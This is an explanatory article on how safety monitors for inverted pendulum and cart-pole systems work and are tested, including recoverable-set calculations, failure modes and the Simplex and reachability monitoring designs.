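# Third-Party Benchmarking of Safety Monitors on the Inverted Pendulum and Other Classical Control Systems

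## What a safety monitor is and why the inverted pendulum is used to test one

A safety monitor is a component that watches a controlled system while it runs and raises an alarm, or hands control to a simpler controller, when the system is likely to fail. Students in an introductory control class at the University of California, Berkeley, learn to balance an inverted pendulum, a rod standing on end on a motorised cart. The controllers they write are often wrong, and a bad one can drive the cart into the wall at full speed, which breaks expensive equipment and could hurt somebody. In *Set-Based Adaptive Safety Control*, Akella, Anderson and Lovell (2019) describe the monitor they built to prevent this, a block of software that sits between the student's controller and the motor. Every two milliseconds, it compares the cart's position and velocity with a safe region calculated beforehand. While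 the cart is inside the region, the software passes the student's command to the motor. Once the cart leaves the region, the software overrides the student's controller, drives the cart back to a preset point and shuts the experiment down.

In the field's terms, the cart, track, motor and pole make up the *plant*, the physical or simulated system being controlled. The *controller* is the student's program, which turns measurements into a motor voltage. The *monitor* is the check on position and velocity, and the *fallback controller* is the routine that takes over after an alarm.

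Akella and colleagues defined the safe region by both position and velocity, because a cart near the wall may be moving slowly or quickly. The track allows the cart 0.4 metres of travel on either side of the centre. Using a mathematical model of the cart and a fixed braking law, they computed every combination of position and velocity from which that law keeps the cart within its limits indefinitely. They then shrank this set to 95 percent of its size and checked that the cart, starting from any corner of the smaller set, would still be inside the larger one after a time step at full voltage towards the wall. This margin means the monitor raises the alarm while the fallback controller can still keep the cart within its limits.

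The monitor does not measure the pole, which can fall flat without triggering an alarm, because the stated danger was a collision with the wall. A version that also covered the pole left the students too little usable track. Akella and colleagues report that the cart-only monitor worked in every test, including tests with a swinging pole, which their model had left out. They were testing their own work, and they do not give the number of tests or how often the software interrupted students when there was no danger. This evidence is good enough for a teaching laboratory, but it leaves out most of what someone would need to decide whether to trust a monitor on a more dangerous system.

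Engineers now propose the same arrangement for systems far less predictable than a student's controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025) describes a version in which a neural network replaces the student's controller. The design assumes the network can't be trusted, so a monitor switches to a simpler controller when the state looks dangerous. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2025) lists other names for such monitors in the literature, including safety kernel, safety bag, checker and guardian agent. It describes simplicity as one of their key characteristics, because a monitor has to be more reliable than the system it monitors.

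### Faults, failures and unfamiliar inputs

A *fault* is something that goes wrong in a part of the system, such as an angle sensor starting to read two degrees off. A *failure* is a violation of the stated safety condition, such as the pole leaning past a set angle or the cart reaching the end of its track. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues gave the standard definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), which place "error" between fault and failure. Laprie describes the three as a chain in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, where an active fault produces an error inside the system, and an error that spreads produces a failure.

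A *failure mode* is the way a system fails. Suppose the controller with the bad sensor uses only the angle. It will hold the pole at a steady two-degree lean, because the sensor reads zero there. To keep the pole at that angle, it must keep accelerating the cart at about a third of a metre per second squared. A cart that starts from rest in the middle of a 4.8-metre track will run out of track in under four seconds, with the pole still nearly upright. A dead motor causes a different failure mode, in which the cart stays put and the pole topples.

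The sensor fault need not cause a failure. Lundberg and Roberge (2003), in *Classical Dual-Inverted-Pendulum Control*, point out that a controller must measure the cart's position to avoid driving off the track. If it does, the two-degree error only makes the cart settle somewhat off centre, where it can stay indefinitely. A monitor that raises an alarm in this case has detected a real fault but predicted a failure that does not happen.

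Much of the current interest in monitors concerns *learned controllers*, whose behaviour comes from training rather than a hand-written control law. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small neural network, with a single hidden layer of 64 neurons, to control the pendulum on a cart. They rewarded it for every time step in which the pole stayed up and the cart stayed near the centre. A controller like this is trained only on certain poles under certain conditions. An input unlike its training data is *out-of-distribution*, and people have long worried, with reason, about how neural networks behave on such inputs.

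Lin and colleagues varied gravity and the pole's length and mass, averaging 100 simulated runs for each setting. Under many settings, the motion became very unlike the training runs while the system stayed comfortably safe. On average, the controller coped with changes in mass but did worse under stronger gravity and over a certain range of pole lengths. The runs lasted at most 20 time steps, well under a second if each step is the usual fiftieth of a second, so they don't show whether the controller can keep the pole balanced for long. Still, the results show that an alarm for unfamiliar input is different from an alarm for approaching failure, though the two are easy to confuse. Ferreira and colleagues add that familiar data are not always safe either.

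### The pendulum and the cart-pole

The simplest inverted pendulum is a rod on a pivot, with a motor that applies torque at the pivot. Its state is two numbers, the angle from vertical and the speed at which that angle is changing. The rod is stable when it hangs straight down and can also balance pointing straight up, but there the slightest push makes it fall.

In the *cart-pole*, the hinge has no motor, so the controller can act on the pole only by moving the cart beneath it. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The inverted pendulum has many other variants. The Furuta pendulum, which Nesti and colleagues used, has its rod mounted on a rotating arm, and *The inverted Pendulum* (Boubaker, 2014) lists double, triple and quadruple versions.

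Most researchers meet the cart-pole as free software. Farama's *Cart Pole* documents a widely used simulation in which the controller pushes the cart either left or right with a fixed force at each step. Each run starts with all four numbers close to zero. It fails if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart's centre moves more than 2.4 units from the middle, and succeeds if it lasts 500 steps. Lin and colleagues defined safety by the same two limits.

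The 12-degree limit is a convention. Nothing breaks when the pole passes it, and a strong enough motor could still bring the pole back upright. The wall in the Berkeley laboratory is a physical limit. A tester has to know which kind of limit a benchmark uses before interpreting its failure counts.

### What a tester gains from a simple system

Engineers test safety monitors on the inverted pendulum mainly because they know its equations. Gravity tips the pole over, the cart's acceleration tips it back, and Lundberg and Roberge write the whole motion in one line. Given the state at some instant and the motor's limits, a tester can calculate whether any action could still have saved the pole. The tester can therefore mark an alarm as timely or too late without asking the monitor's builder. On a real rig, the calculation is only as accurate as the measured masses and lengths, but those are easy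 to measure.

Failure is also easy to recognise with the pendulum. Two people who read the same log of angles will agree on the step at which the pole passed 12 degrees, so when the alarm and the log disagree, the tester can attribute the mistake to the monitor rather than to whoever labelled the data. Failure is harder to specify in the task that Ferreira and colleagues survey, where a neural network interprets camera images, because even a clear aim such as "do not hit a person" is hard to turn into a condition on raw pixels that a monitor can check.

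A simulated fault can be repeated exactly, so a tester can compare the same fall with and without the monitor's intervention, or under two rival monitors, and attribute any difference to the monitor. Real accidents rarely allow this comparison. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a run-time assurance experiment gave a pendulum 0.7 times its expected mass, and the safety layer intervened on about 30 percent of time steps, though the rate varied very widely between runs. At 1.3 times the expected mass, it intervened on about 5 percent. The wide variation seems to come from the starting angle, since runs that began near upright went well and runs that began further over needed frequent intervention. A tester can check this explanation by repeating the runs from the same starting angles.

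Exact repetition is not unique to the pendulum. *RESCUE* (2026) applies the same method to learned controllers for simulated robot arms, and all 3,000 of its replays from saved checkpoints reproduced the recorded movements with no deviation.

Testers need many runs because good monitors rarely make mistakes. To claim with 95 percent confidence that a monitor raises a false alarm in fewer than one run in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 healthy runs with no alarms. A laptop can simulate that many cart-pole runs in minutes. Doing 3,000 stall tests on real aircraft is impractical, and a handful of clean runs would support only a very weak claim.

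The inverted pendulum also tests a monitor's speed. For small leans, the time scale of the fall is the square root of the rod's length divided by gravity, which Lundberg and Roberge calculate as a tenth of a second for a 9.8-centimetre rod. Once the rod is falling, its lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each such interval, so if a monitor takes 50 milliseconds to reach a decision, the lean grows by about 65 percent in the meantime. Nesti and colleagues chose the pendulum to test whether their system could react in real time. They ran the neural network under an ordinary operating system, where its outputs may come late, and kept the monitor in an isolated part of the same chip with predictable timing. If a monitor keeps up with a short rod, its computation is fast enough for that rod's fall. Testers can make the trial harder by using an even shorter rod, since a quarter of the length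 halves the time available.

Finally, researchers can buy or build a physical inverted pendulum. Nesti and colleagues used a commercial rig from Quanser, a maker of laboratory equipment, and Krauss, in *Inverted Pendulum Projects in Controls Education*, designed a cart and pendulum cheap enough for students to take home. Farama's simulated track has no friction, but a real rig has friction, sensor noise and delay, so any model of the plant that a monitor relies on will be slightly wrong. Hardware tests show whether the monitor tolerates that error. In the Berkeley tests, for example, the swinging pole pulled the cart in ways that the builders' calculation had ignored.

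### How the pendulum became a standard test

The inverted pendulum was originally used in teaching, to show how feedback can steady something that would otherwise fall over. Boubaker traces this use to the 1950s and credits the first solution to James Roberge, who described it in a bachelor's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1960. Control theorists then applied new methods to the same problem, and Boubaker's survey lists twelve families of control design that researchers have illustrated on it, from simple on-off switching to neural networks.

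The inverted pendulum later became a test problem in machine learning. Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers had a program learn to balance a pole in the 1960s, and Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, made the task a landmark of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Their program received a signal only when the pole fell or the cart hit a stop, and had to work out which of its many earlier pushes had caused the failure. Farama's version is based directly on theirs. The limits that now define "unsafe" in papers on monitoring were therefore originally used to tell a learning program that a trial had ended, and did not come from a safety analysis.

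Researchers have been modifying the plant for nearly as long. In 1985 Selfridge, Sutton and Barto, in *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, made the pole ten times heavier, shortened it, cut the track from 4.8 metres to 2 metres, and biased the motor to push harder in one direction, to see how a learner adapts. After training on the ordinary pole, the learner failed about 20 more times before mastering the heavy one, compared with 86 failures for a learner that began with the heavy pole. Those changes would serve today as faults or out-of-distribution conditions in a test of a monitor. Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, then took the 1983 learner from simulation to a physical pendulum, which they believed nobody had done before.

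The inverted pendulum gives a monitor's builder a test problem with known equations, cheap hardware and sixty years of literature, and an independent tester can use the same advantages to check the builder's claims. A good detection score on such a system shows at least that the monitor caught the faults tested, on that plant, with those limits. People usually want it to show that the monitor also deserves some trust when the plant is a robot or a vehicle and the controller is a large neural network. There is reason to be cautious about that inference, because one monitor in the *RESCUE* experiments was good at telling failing runs from sound ones but had a false-alarm rate of 26.5 percent against a target of 5 percent.

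## How an inverted pendulum fails and when failure becomes unavoidable

If an inverted pendulum has a weak motor, it can tip too far for the motor to bring it back while it still looks nearly upright. The equation of motion determines how early this happens, and it is short enough to work through by hand.

Take a mass m at the end of a weightless rod of length l, with a motor at the pivot. Let θ be the rod's angle from vertical in radians, and T the motor's torque, positive when it pushes the rod towards positive θ. Then

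m l² × angular acceleration = m g l sin θ + T

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The gravity term grows as the rod leans further, but the motor can't supply more than some maximum torque, T_max. Kang and Zhang (2026), in *Adaptive Data Harvesting for Efficient Neural Network Learning with Universal Constraints*, used this equation with a friction term added. They note that the torque limit makes the pendulum unrecoverable once it strays too far from vertical.

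For small angles sin θ is almost equal to θ, and dividing by m l² gives

angular acceleration = λ² θ + T / (m l²), with λ = √(g/l)

With the motor off, the rod's motion is a mixture of two parts, one growing as e^(λt) and the other shrinking as e^(−λt). Only the growing part is dangerous. To isolate it, add the angle and the angular velocity ω in the right proportion:

z = θ + ω/λ

Differentiating z and substituting the equation of motion gives

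rate of change of z = λ (z + T / (m g l))

Suppose z is positive. The motor opposes its growth most strongly at full torque, T = −T_max. If z is larger than T_max/(m g l), the right-hand side is still positive, so z keeps growing and the rod falls whatever the controller does. If z is smaller, full torque shrinks it, and the controller can bring it to zero and let the rest of the motion die away. The *recoverable set*, meaning the states from which some permitted control action can still prevent failure, is therefore every state in which |z| is below T_max/(m g l).

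Roboticists use the same quantity for legged machines. *HULK* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots that carry and push loads, derives it for a robot modelled as an inverted pendulum, where it becomes the "capture point", the place on the ground where the robot would have to centre its weight to stop. According to *Instantaneous Capture Input for Balancing the Variable Height Inverted Pendulum* (2021), this point alone determines whether the linear model can come to rest without changing its support. *HULK* adds that a capture point outside the feet does not necessarily mean a fall, because the robot can take a step. Whether failure is unavoidable therefore depends on the available actions, and a rod on a fixed pivot with one motor has no equivalent of a step.

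The limit also applies to other unstable systems. *Saturated feedback stabilizability to trajectories for the Schlögl parabolic equation* (2021) proves that a controller of bounded strength cannot exponentially stabilise a simple unstable system from every starting state. Stein (2003) discussed the combined effects of instability and limited actuators in *Respect the unstable*, and wrote that inadequate control systems in such cases had led to deaths.

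### A worked example

Let the mass be 1 kg, the rod 1 m long and the maximum torque 2 N·m. Then λ is about 3.13 per second, m g l is 9.81 N·m, and the limit on |z| is 2/9.81, or about 0.204 radians. For a rod at rest, this is a lean of 11.7 degrees. (The 12-degree limit in Farama's cart-pole has nothing to do with this, and the closeness is a coincidence.)

A rod that leans only 5 degrees but is moving outward at 0.5 radians per second has a z of 0.087 + 0.160 = 0.247, so the motor can no longer save it. A monitor with an alarm threshold at 10 degrees will not yet have raised an alarm, and when it does, it will be too late. Angle thresholds can also cause false alarms. A rod at 15 degrees that is swinging back towards vertical at 0.5 radians per second has a z of about 0.10, so the motor can save it, but the same monitor would already have raised the alarm.

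With the motor off, a z of 0.05, which is a lean of just under 3 degrees at rest, grows to the limit in about 0.45 seconds. Detection, decision and the fallback controller's first effective push must all happen within that time. If they take 0.1 seconds together, z grows by 37 percent in the meantime, so the monitor has to act before z reaches 0.149. *State-Space Characterization of Balance Capabilities in Biped Systems with Segmented Feet* makes a similar point about walking robots, which must stay within the limit to keep their balance but must also shift their weight fast enough.

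### Where the linear model is only approximate

Replacing sin θ with θ slightly overstates the effect of gravity. With sin θ, the largest lean at which the example motor can hold the rod is 11.8 degrees instead of 11.7, and the fastest recoverable outward speed at a 5-degree lean is 0.367 radians per second instead of 0.365. A 5 percent error in the measured mass would change these limits much more.

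The linear model isn't always conservative, because it overestimates how much gravity slows a rod that swings up fast from a wide lean on the other side. From 29 degrees on that side, the true limit on z is about 0.200, so the model classifies a few states as recoverable when the motor cannot save them.

The linear limit is not useful for a strong motor. Any motor that can exceed 9.81 N·m can hold this rod out horizontally and lift it from any angle, while the formula would put the limit at about one radian. The model also leaves out friction, which slows the fall, and motor lag, which leaves less time for a rescue. "Unrecoverable" means only that the rod will fall. A weak motor can often get it upright again later by swinging it back and forth.

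A particular controller may also fail from states inside the recoverable set. Kang and Zhang stabilised their pendulum with a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems near a balance point, and studied the states from which it succeeds. A monitor that hands control to a fallback must use the set of states from which that fallback succeeds, as in the Berkeley laboratory, where the safe region came from one fixed braking law.

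### Too little torque and too much delay

Torque saturation is the failure mode that follows directly from the equation. A disturbance pushes the rod until z passes the limit, and the motor's maximum torque is then too small to bring it back. In the log, torque stays at its maximum while z keeps rising. Maximum torque alone is weak evidence of failure, because a controller may reach full torque well inside the recoverable set and then bring the rod back. The onset is sudden after a knock and gradual under a slowly rising load, such as a strengthening wind that takes up more and more of the motor's torque.

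Feedback delay can topple the rod even when the motor is strong enough. Most simple pendulum controllers use *proportional-derivative control*, in which the torque opposes the angle with a strength P and the angular velocity with a strength D. P must exceed m g l, otherwise gravity outpulls the motor at every angle. If the controller acts on measurements that are τ seconds old, a motion of the form e^(st) has to satisfy

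s² − λ² + (p + d s) e^(−sτ) = 0

where p and d are P and D divided by m l². The combinations of p and d that keep the rod up form a D-shaped region. *Dynamics of Simple Balancing Models with State Dependent Switching Control* (2011) recalls that this region shrinks to a point at a critical delay, and Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, locate the point at p = λ² and d = λ²τ. Expanding the equation there for small s cancels the constant and linear terms and leaves s² multiplied by 1 − λ²τ²/2. That coefficient reaches zero when τ = √2/λ, so the critical delay is

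τ = √(2l/g)

This is also the time a stone takes to fall the length of the rod, which is 0.45 seconds for a one-metre rod and 0.14 seconds for the 9.8-centimetre rod in the previous section. *Bifurcation Analysis of Systems with Delays* (2020) makes the same point by rescaling time, so that shortening a pendulum is equivalent to lengthening its delay.

Kovacs and colleagues tested the formula on 27 people who balanced a simulated stick with a computer mouse while the software added delay in steps of 50 milliseconds. The shortest stick they could balance grew with the square of the delay, as the formula predicts.

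A real controller needs a delay shorter than the critical value given by the formula, because at that value only one exact pair of gains works. Kovacs and colleagues calculate that if the controller must tolerate a 10 percent error in the angle gain, the shortest stick it is guaranteed to balance becomes more than twice as long. For the one-metre rod, that cuts the permissible delay from 0.45 to about 0.29 seconds. The formula also assumes unlimited torque, and it does not apply to controllers that predict the present state from old measurements.

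The usual sign of excessive delay is an oscillation that grows with each swing, with the torque lagging behind the angle. The failure builds gradually, although the delay may have begun suddenly, for instance when a computer became overloaded.

### Faulty sensors, motors and models

On a fixed pivot, a biased angle sensor makes the rod lean by more than the bias. If the example pendulum has P set to twice m g l and its sensor reads 2 degrees too far to the right, the rod settles 4 degrees to the left. The sensor then reads 2 degrees left, and the motor holds the rod there with a steady 0.68 N·m. With this controller the lean is twice the bias, so the rod falls once the bias reaches about 5.8 degrees. A sensor that drifts by a tenth of a degree per second reaches that bias in just under a minute.

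When the rod reaches its limit of 11.7 degrees, the sensor reads 5.8, so a monitor that relies on the same sensor calculates a z only half as large as the true one. The torque reveals the error, because the motor would need about 1 N·m to hold the rod still at a true lean of 5.8 degrees, but it is supplying 2. A sudden bias also causes a jump between two readings that no torque could have produced, while drift appears only as a slow trend in the average torque.

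A stuck motor is easier to notice, because the acceleration doesn't change when the command does, but harder to recover from, because the controller has no working actuator left. If the motor sticks at full torque, it drives a perfectly balanced rod past 0.204 in 0.22 seconds. If it goes dead, the rod stays up until a small disturbance tips it, and then z grows as it did in the 0.45-second example. The failure starts suddenly, and the recoverable set almost disappears at the same moment. Without a second motor, even an instant alarm cannot keep the rod up and can only give people time to get out of the way.

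When heat or a draining battery weakens the motor, the recoverable set shrinks in proportion. At half strength, the example limit falls from 11.7 to 5.8 degrees, and a monitor that still uses the old limit will classify unrecoverable states as safe. Weakening also lowers the controller's effective gains, so if P is twice m g l, a motor at half strength can no longer balance the rod.

A pendulum that is beginning to fail recovers more slowly from small disturbances, but how clearly this shows depends on the controller. Zelei, Milton and colleagues (2021), in *Response to perturbation during quiet standing resembles delayed state feedback*, modelled ten people as inverted pendulums regaining their balance after the sudden release of a weight. For one person's parameters, a 10 percent change in the gains that give the fastest recovery could cut the recovery rate from 2.98 to 1.84 per second.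 With somewhat higher gains, the same change cut it only from 2.59 to 2.38. A slightly weakened motor would therefore be obvious with the fastest-recovery gains but easy to miss with the higher ones. Zelei and colleagues also note that a relative error in a sensor has the same effect as a relative error in a gain, so a tester can't identify the faulty part from recovery speed alone.

A wrong mass or length in the controller's model also moves the limit. If the example mass is really 1.5 kg, the limit falls to 7.8 degrees. A 1.5-metre rod also lowers the limit to 7.8 degrees, but it falls more slowly. Either error makes the acceleration differ from the predicted one by a constant factor. A wrong length is detectable even with the motor off, but a wrong mass is detectable only when the motor pushes, because mass cancels out of free fall. These errors are usually present from the start, though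 a load that drops off the rod changes its mass suddenly.

Length errors are easy to make because a real rod's weight is spread along its whole length. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) treats a uniform stick as a point mass at two-thirds of its length. Using the full length instead overestimates the time scale of the fall by about 22 percent.

Stronger pushes can also cause a failure. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, show a cart-pole controller that keeps the pole up when each push is 10 newtons. When each push is 20 newtons, the pole swings further than expected and falls.

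### Running out of track

On the cart-pole, every rescue uses up track, because the cart has to move under the leaning pole.

The calculation for the pivot carries over. If x is the cart's position and v its velocity, the quantity that matters for small leans is

x + v/λ + l z

and it has to stay between the two ends of the track. This is the capture point of the walking robot again, with the cart in place of the feet. Put the one-metre pendulum on a track that reaches 2.4 metres either side of the centre. Let the cart be 1.5 metres out and moving outward at 3 metres per second, with the pole exactly vertical and not rotating. The sum is 1.5 + 0.96, or about 2.46 metres, so the pole and the cart cannot both stay within their limits. Braking would tip the pole outward, and the cart would have no room left to get back under it.

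The cart may still be worth saving even if the pole is going to fall. A monitor like the one at Berkeley can let the pole drop and stop the cart, if it acts while there is enough track left to brake.

When the cart runs out of track, the log usually shows a slow drift in the cart's position while the pole's angle stays normal. A monitor that tracks only the angle will miss this failure.

### Crashed or late software

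When the control program crashes or misses its deadline, the motor gets no new command. Depending on the electronics, it either switches off or holds the last torque. If z is 0.05, the rod has 0.45 seconds if the motor switches off and 0.15 seconds if it holds full torque in the wrong direction. The first sign is that commands stop or carry old timestamps, since the rod's motion may look normal for a few more cycles. If the program slows down under load rather than crashing, the problem may develop gradually.

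Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018), in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, studied whether a computer can reboot while balancing a pendulum without letting it fall. They assumed the motor holds its last command during the reboot. An untrusted "mission controller", which could be a neural network, normally controls the pendulum, and a verified "base controller" is the fallback. In each 50-millisecond cycle, a decision module predicts where the mission controller's command would take the pendulum. It accepts the command only if the pendulum would stay within safe limits and be inside a precomputed recoverable region both after one cycle and after one cycle plus a full restart. If the decision module or the base controller produces no output in time, a hardware timer restarts the whole computer.

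The restart had to be short, because a longer one shrinks the region from which the base controller can guarantee safety. Jagtap and colleagues cut the restart time from seconds to under 250 milliseconds by changing the boot software.

Jagtap and colleagues injected seven kinds of fault. In three, the fault was in the control application. The mission controller produced no output, pushed with maximum force in the wrong direction, or ran late, and the base controller took over without a restart. Two were timing faults that could start in the application or the operating system. In one, an extra task held the serial port too long, so the command could not reach the motor. In the other, a task ran longer than its declared worst case and took processor time that the trusted components needed. The last two were a frozen operating system and a reboot of the computer. The timing and operating-system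 faults triggered restarts, and the researchers report that the system stayed safe and recovered in every case.

The restart experiments used a real controller board and a real laboratory helicopter, but the pendulum was simulated on a PC and was easy to recover. Its λ is 1 per second, which corresponds to a rod nearly 10 metres long, and the control input was strong enough to hold the rod at leans far beyond 45 degrees, the angle defined as failure. During a 300-millisecond outage with no control, z grows by 35 percent on that pendulum, compared with 156 percent on a one-metre rod. The paper reports neither the number of trials nor how close the pendulum was to its limits when each fault began. The results show that the restart mechanism works, but give little idea of how often it would save a faster pendulum.

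The design also depends on three assumptions that the injected faults did not test. The first is that the hardware is reliable. The second is that the base controller and decision module may stop producing output but never produce incorrect output. The third is that after a restart, the system runs for at least as long as the restart took before the next system-level fault.

### Three meanings of "known failure mode"

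Once someone has listed a failure mode, a tester can inject it, as Jagtap and colleagues did with a frozen operating system. But a listed mode may have no known threshold, so the tester can't say how severe the fault has to be before the pendulum fails.

Other failure modes are known well enough that their boundaries can be calculated. For the example pendulum, |z| must stay below 0.204 and the delay below 0.45 seconds. When P is twice m g l, the sensor bias must stay below 5.8 degrees. The computing time grows quickly for larger systems. Jagtap and colleagues needed four hours on a laptop to find the safe region of their helicopter, using a linear model with six state variables.

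In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) label each state by whether the system could reach an unsafe state from it within a given time. They note that for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, no algorithm can decide this question except for fairly restrictive classes of system, so the available tools give approximate answers.

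This section's catalogue of failure modes is incomplete. It omits frozen sensors, loose pivots and bent rods. Even a complete list of single faults would miss failures caused by combinations of faults. In the example, a 2-degree sensor bias alone produces a harmless 4-degree lean, and the rod also stays up if the only fault is that the motor drops to 60 percent of its strength. With both faults, the controller would settle at a lean of 12 degrees, but the weakened motor can hold the rod only up to 7 degrees, so the rod falls.

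Zhang and colleagues face the same difficulty. They define a controller's robustness as the full range of deviations under which it still meets its specification, but they consider that range intractable to compute, so they search for the smallest deviation that causes a violation. Finding such a deviation proves that the controller can fail, but a search that finds none may have missed a weakness.

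In the pendulum model, every fall has to pass through the limit on z, whatever caused it, so a monitor that tracks z can catch falls from causes that nobody listed. But the monitor needs correct readings of angle and speed, and correct values for the rod's mass and length and the motor's strength. A biased sensor, a weakened motor or an unexpected load makes one of those inputs wrong, so the monitor miscalculates z or the limit.

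## How the main kinds of monitor work on the pendulum

The simplest monitor for the pendulum computes z, the combination of angle and speed from the previous section, and raises an alarm as |z| approaches its limit. It relies on accurate sensor readings and model values, but these usually contain small errors. Most plants also have no such formula, so engineers have developed other monitors. These measure different things, and each misses different problems. The examples use the same pendulum as before, with a limit of 0.204 on |z|. When the motor is off, z takes 0.45 seconds to grow from 0.05 to that limit.

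### Switching controllers at the edge of a safe region

The *Simplex architecture* came out of industrial software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) explains that factories and the military were keeping outdated control software because a mistake in an upgrade could stop a plant. Simplex was meant to solve this problem. In one of the paper's examples, a line manager refused to install a research department's improved production process because the last change to the control code had shut down the whole process.

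The usual protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and let them vote, but voting does not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote the new ones, and if they upgrade a majority, the new copies win even when they have a bug. Sha and his colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University instead kept a simple, trusted controller running beside the new one. They judged the new controller by the state of the plant, so the two controllers could issue different commands as long as both met the safety requirements.

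Sha and colleagues gave their demonstration on an inverted pendulum controlled by a personal computer. They invited audience members to change the control software while it was running and to insert any bug they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, the changes could improve the control but could not degrade it. This is a better test than most builders run on their own work, because outsiders chose the bugs. But the report doesn't include the number of bugs tried or how close the pendulum came to falling. The audience could also damage only the application software, not the sensors or motor.

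Chen and Sankaranarayanan, in *Model Predictive Real-Time Monitoring of Linear Systems*, recount how Seto and colleagues originally set the switching boundary for Simplex, by computing a feedback law together with an ellipsoid of states that it can bring back to balance. Nesti and colleagues use the same idea on their Furuta pendulum. The monitor's input is a list x of four numbers, the angles of the arm and the pole and the speeds at which they change. It computes an instability index

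V = xᵀ Q x

where Q is a fixed table of 16 numbers, chosen to make the ellipsoid V < 1 as large as possible while keeping it inside the region from which the fallback controller succeeds. The index is zero at perfect balance. When it reaches 1, the monitor disconnects the neural network and the fallback takes over. The network gets control back only when the index drops below 0.1, because a single threshold for both changes could make the system flip rapidly between controllers. The monitor also switches if the network has not delivered a fresh command in time.

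The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 769 adjustable parameters. Nesti and colleagues trained it in simulation with an evolutionary algorithm, adding random pushes to make it robust to them. On the real rig, the monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and the control task every 4. Computing the index takes less than half a microsecond. The whole loop, including sending the state to the network and receiving a command, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds in 10,000 measurements. The slowest loop finished only about 0.02 milliseconds before its deadline. Ten thousand consecutive loops span only 40 seconds, so a longer run could well produce a late one, although the check for fresh commands should catch it.

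Nesti and colleagues published their result as a recording in which somebody pushes the pendulum and the monitor switches to the fallback. Their experiment shows that the mechanism works on real hardware at the required speed, but they do not report how many pushes they tried, how often the pole fell, or how often the monitor switched unnecessarily.

Their stability argument also requires the monitor to predict where the next command will take the pendulum, because one bad command could carry it from inside the ellipsoid to a state the fallback can't handle. They skipped this prediction to save computing time, reasoning that the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region, and report that the problem never arose in their experiments. In simulations with the model's parameters varied by 5 percent, the fallback recovered from every point they tested on the ellipsoid's edge.

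The example pendulum shows why a small ellipsoid makes the shortcut reasonable. Suppose the fallback applies a torque of −2 m g l z, and the designer keeps the calculation simple by requiring that this torque never reach the motor's maximum inside the safe region. The region then ends at |z| = 0.102, half the true limit. Four milliseconds of full torque in the wrong direction would move z from 0.102 to about 0.106, which is still easily recoverable. The small region also provides lead time, since from 0.102 the rod would take another 0.22 seconds to reach the true limit with the motor off, or 0.09 seconds with the motor pushing the wrong way at full torque. However, the monitor interrupts the learned controller in many states that the controller could have handled.

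The pole stays up whatever the network does, provided that the measurements and the model are right, the ellipsoid is inside the true region, and the switch happens in time. Simplex is attractive for learned controllers because this guarantee requires no assumption about the network, but it does require a working fallback. If the motor loses half its strength, the index still marks every state inside the old region as safe, and when the alarm is raised, the monitor switches to a controller that can no longer keep the pole up.

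### Checking whether any control action can still prevent failure

A *reachability monitor* uses a model to calculate where the plant could go over the next fraction of a second. In one version, the monitor checks whether the fallback could still recover after the current controller has acted for one more step. Jagtap and colleagues used this version in the decision module of their restart experiments.

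Chen and Sankaranarayanan ask a different question, which doesn't depend on the controller. Given the present state, is there any sequence of permitted commands that would keep the plant safe, whatever the disturbances do? Their monitor takes as input an estimate of the state with known error bounds, the latest command, the range of commands the motor can carry out and the range of possible disturbances. For a linear plant, the state N time steps ahead is

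x_N = Φᴺ x₀ + Φᴺ⁻¹ Ψ c₁ + … + Ψ c_N + D_N

where Φ carries the state forward by one step without control, Ψ gives the effect of one step of control, c₁ to c_N are the commands, and D_N is the accumulated effect of the disturbances. The monitor raises an alarm if no choice of commands keeps x_N in the safe set for every possible D_N.

To check this quickly, the monitor shrinks the safe set by the largest effect the disturbances could have. It then looks for a command sequence that ends inside the smaller set, a standard linear programming problem. It keeps predictions for every step up to the horizon and updates them all as new measurements arrive. Nesti and colleagues warn that reachability analysis can be too demanding for real-time hardware. Chen and Sankaranarayanan reduce the load by computing the matrices in advance and handling only linear plants, and report that the online part runs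 quickly on their benchmarks.

The horizon is hard to choose for a pendulum. The rod in the previous section, leaning 5 degrees and moving outward at 0.5 radians per second, is already unrecoverable, but with the motor braking at full torque it takes 0.31 seconds to pass 12 degrees. If 12 degrees is the safety limit, a monitor that looks only 0.2 seconds ahead finds a command sequence that keeps the rod within the limit for that long, so it raises no alarm.

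A very long horizon causes the opposite problem, false alarms, because Chen and Sankaranarayanan's test looks for a command sequence fixed in advance. Suppose gusts can push the example rod with up to 0.3 N·m in either direction. A real controller would detect the rod's movement and correct it, but a fixed sequence cannot, and an uncorrected push of 0.3 N·m moves the rod more than 12 degrees in 0.88 seconds. With a horizon longer than 0.88 seconds, the monitor would raise an alarm even for a motionless, perfectly upright rod.

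Even with a sensible horizon, this kind of alarm comes late, because the monitor raises it only when it can no longer find a command sequence that is sure to work. With a half-second horizon and an allowance for the same gusts, the monitor raises an alarm for a rod at rest at a lean of 10.8 degrees. The true limit is 11.7 degrees, and with the motor off, the rod reaches it in less than 0.03 seconds.

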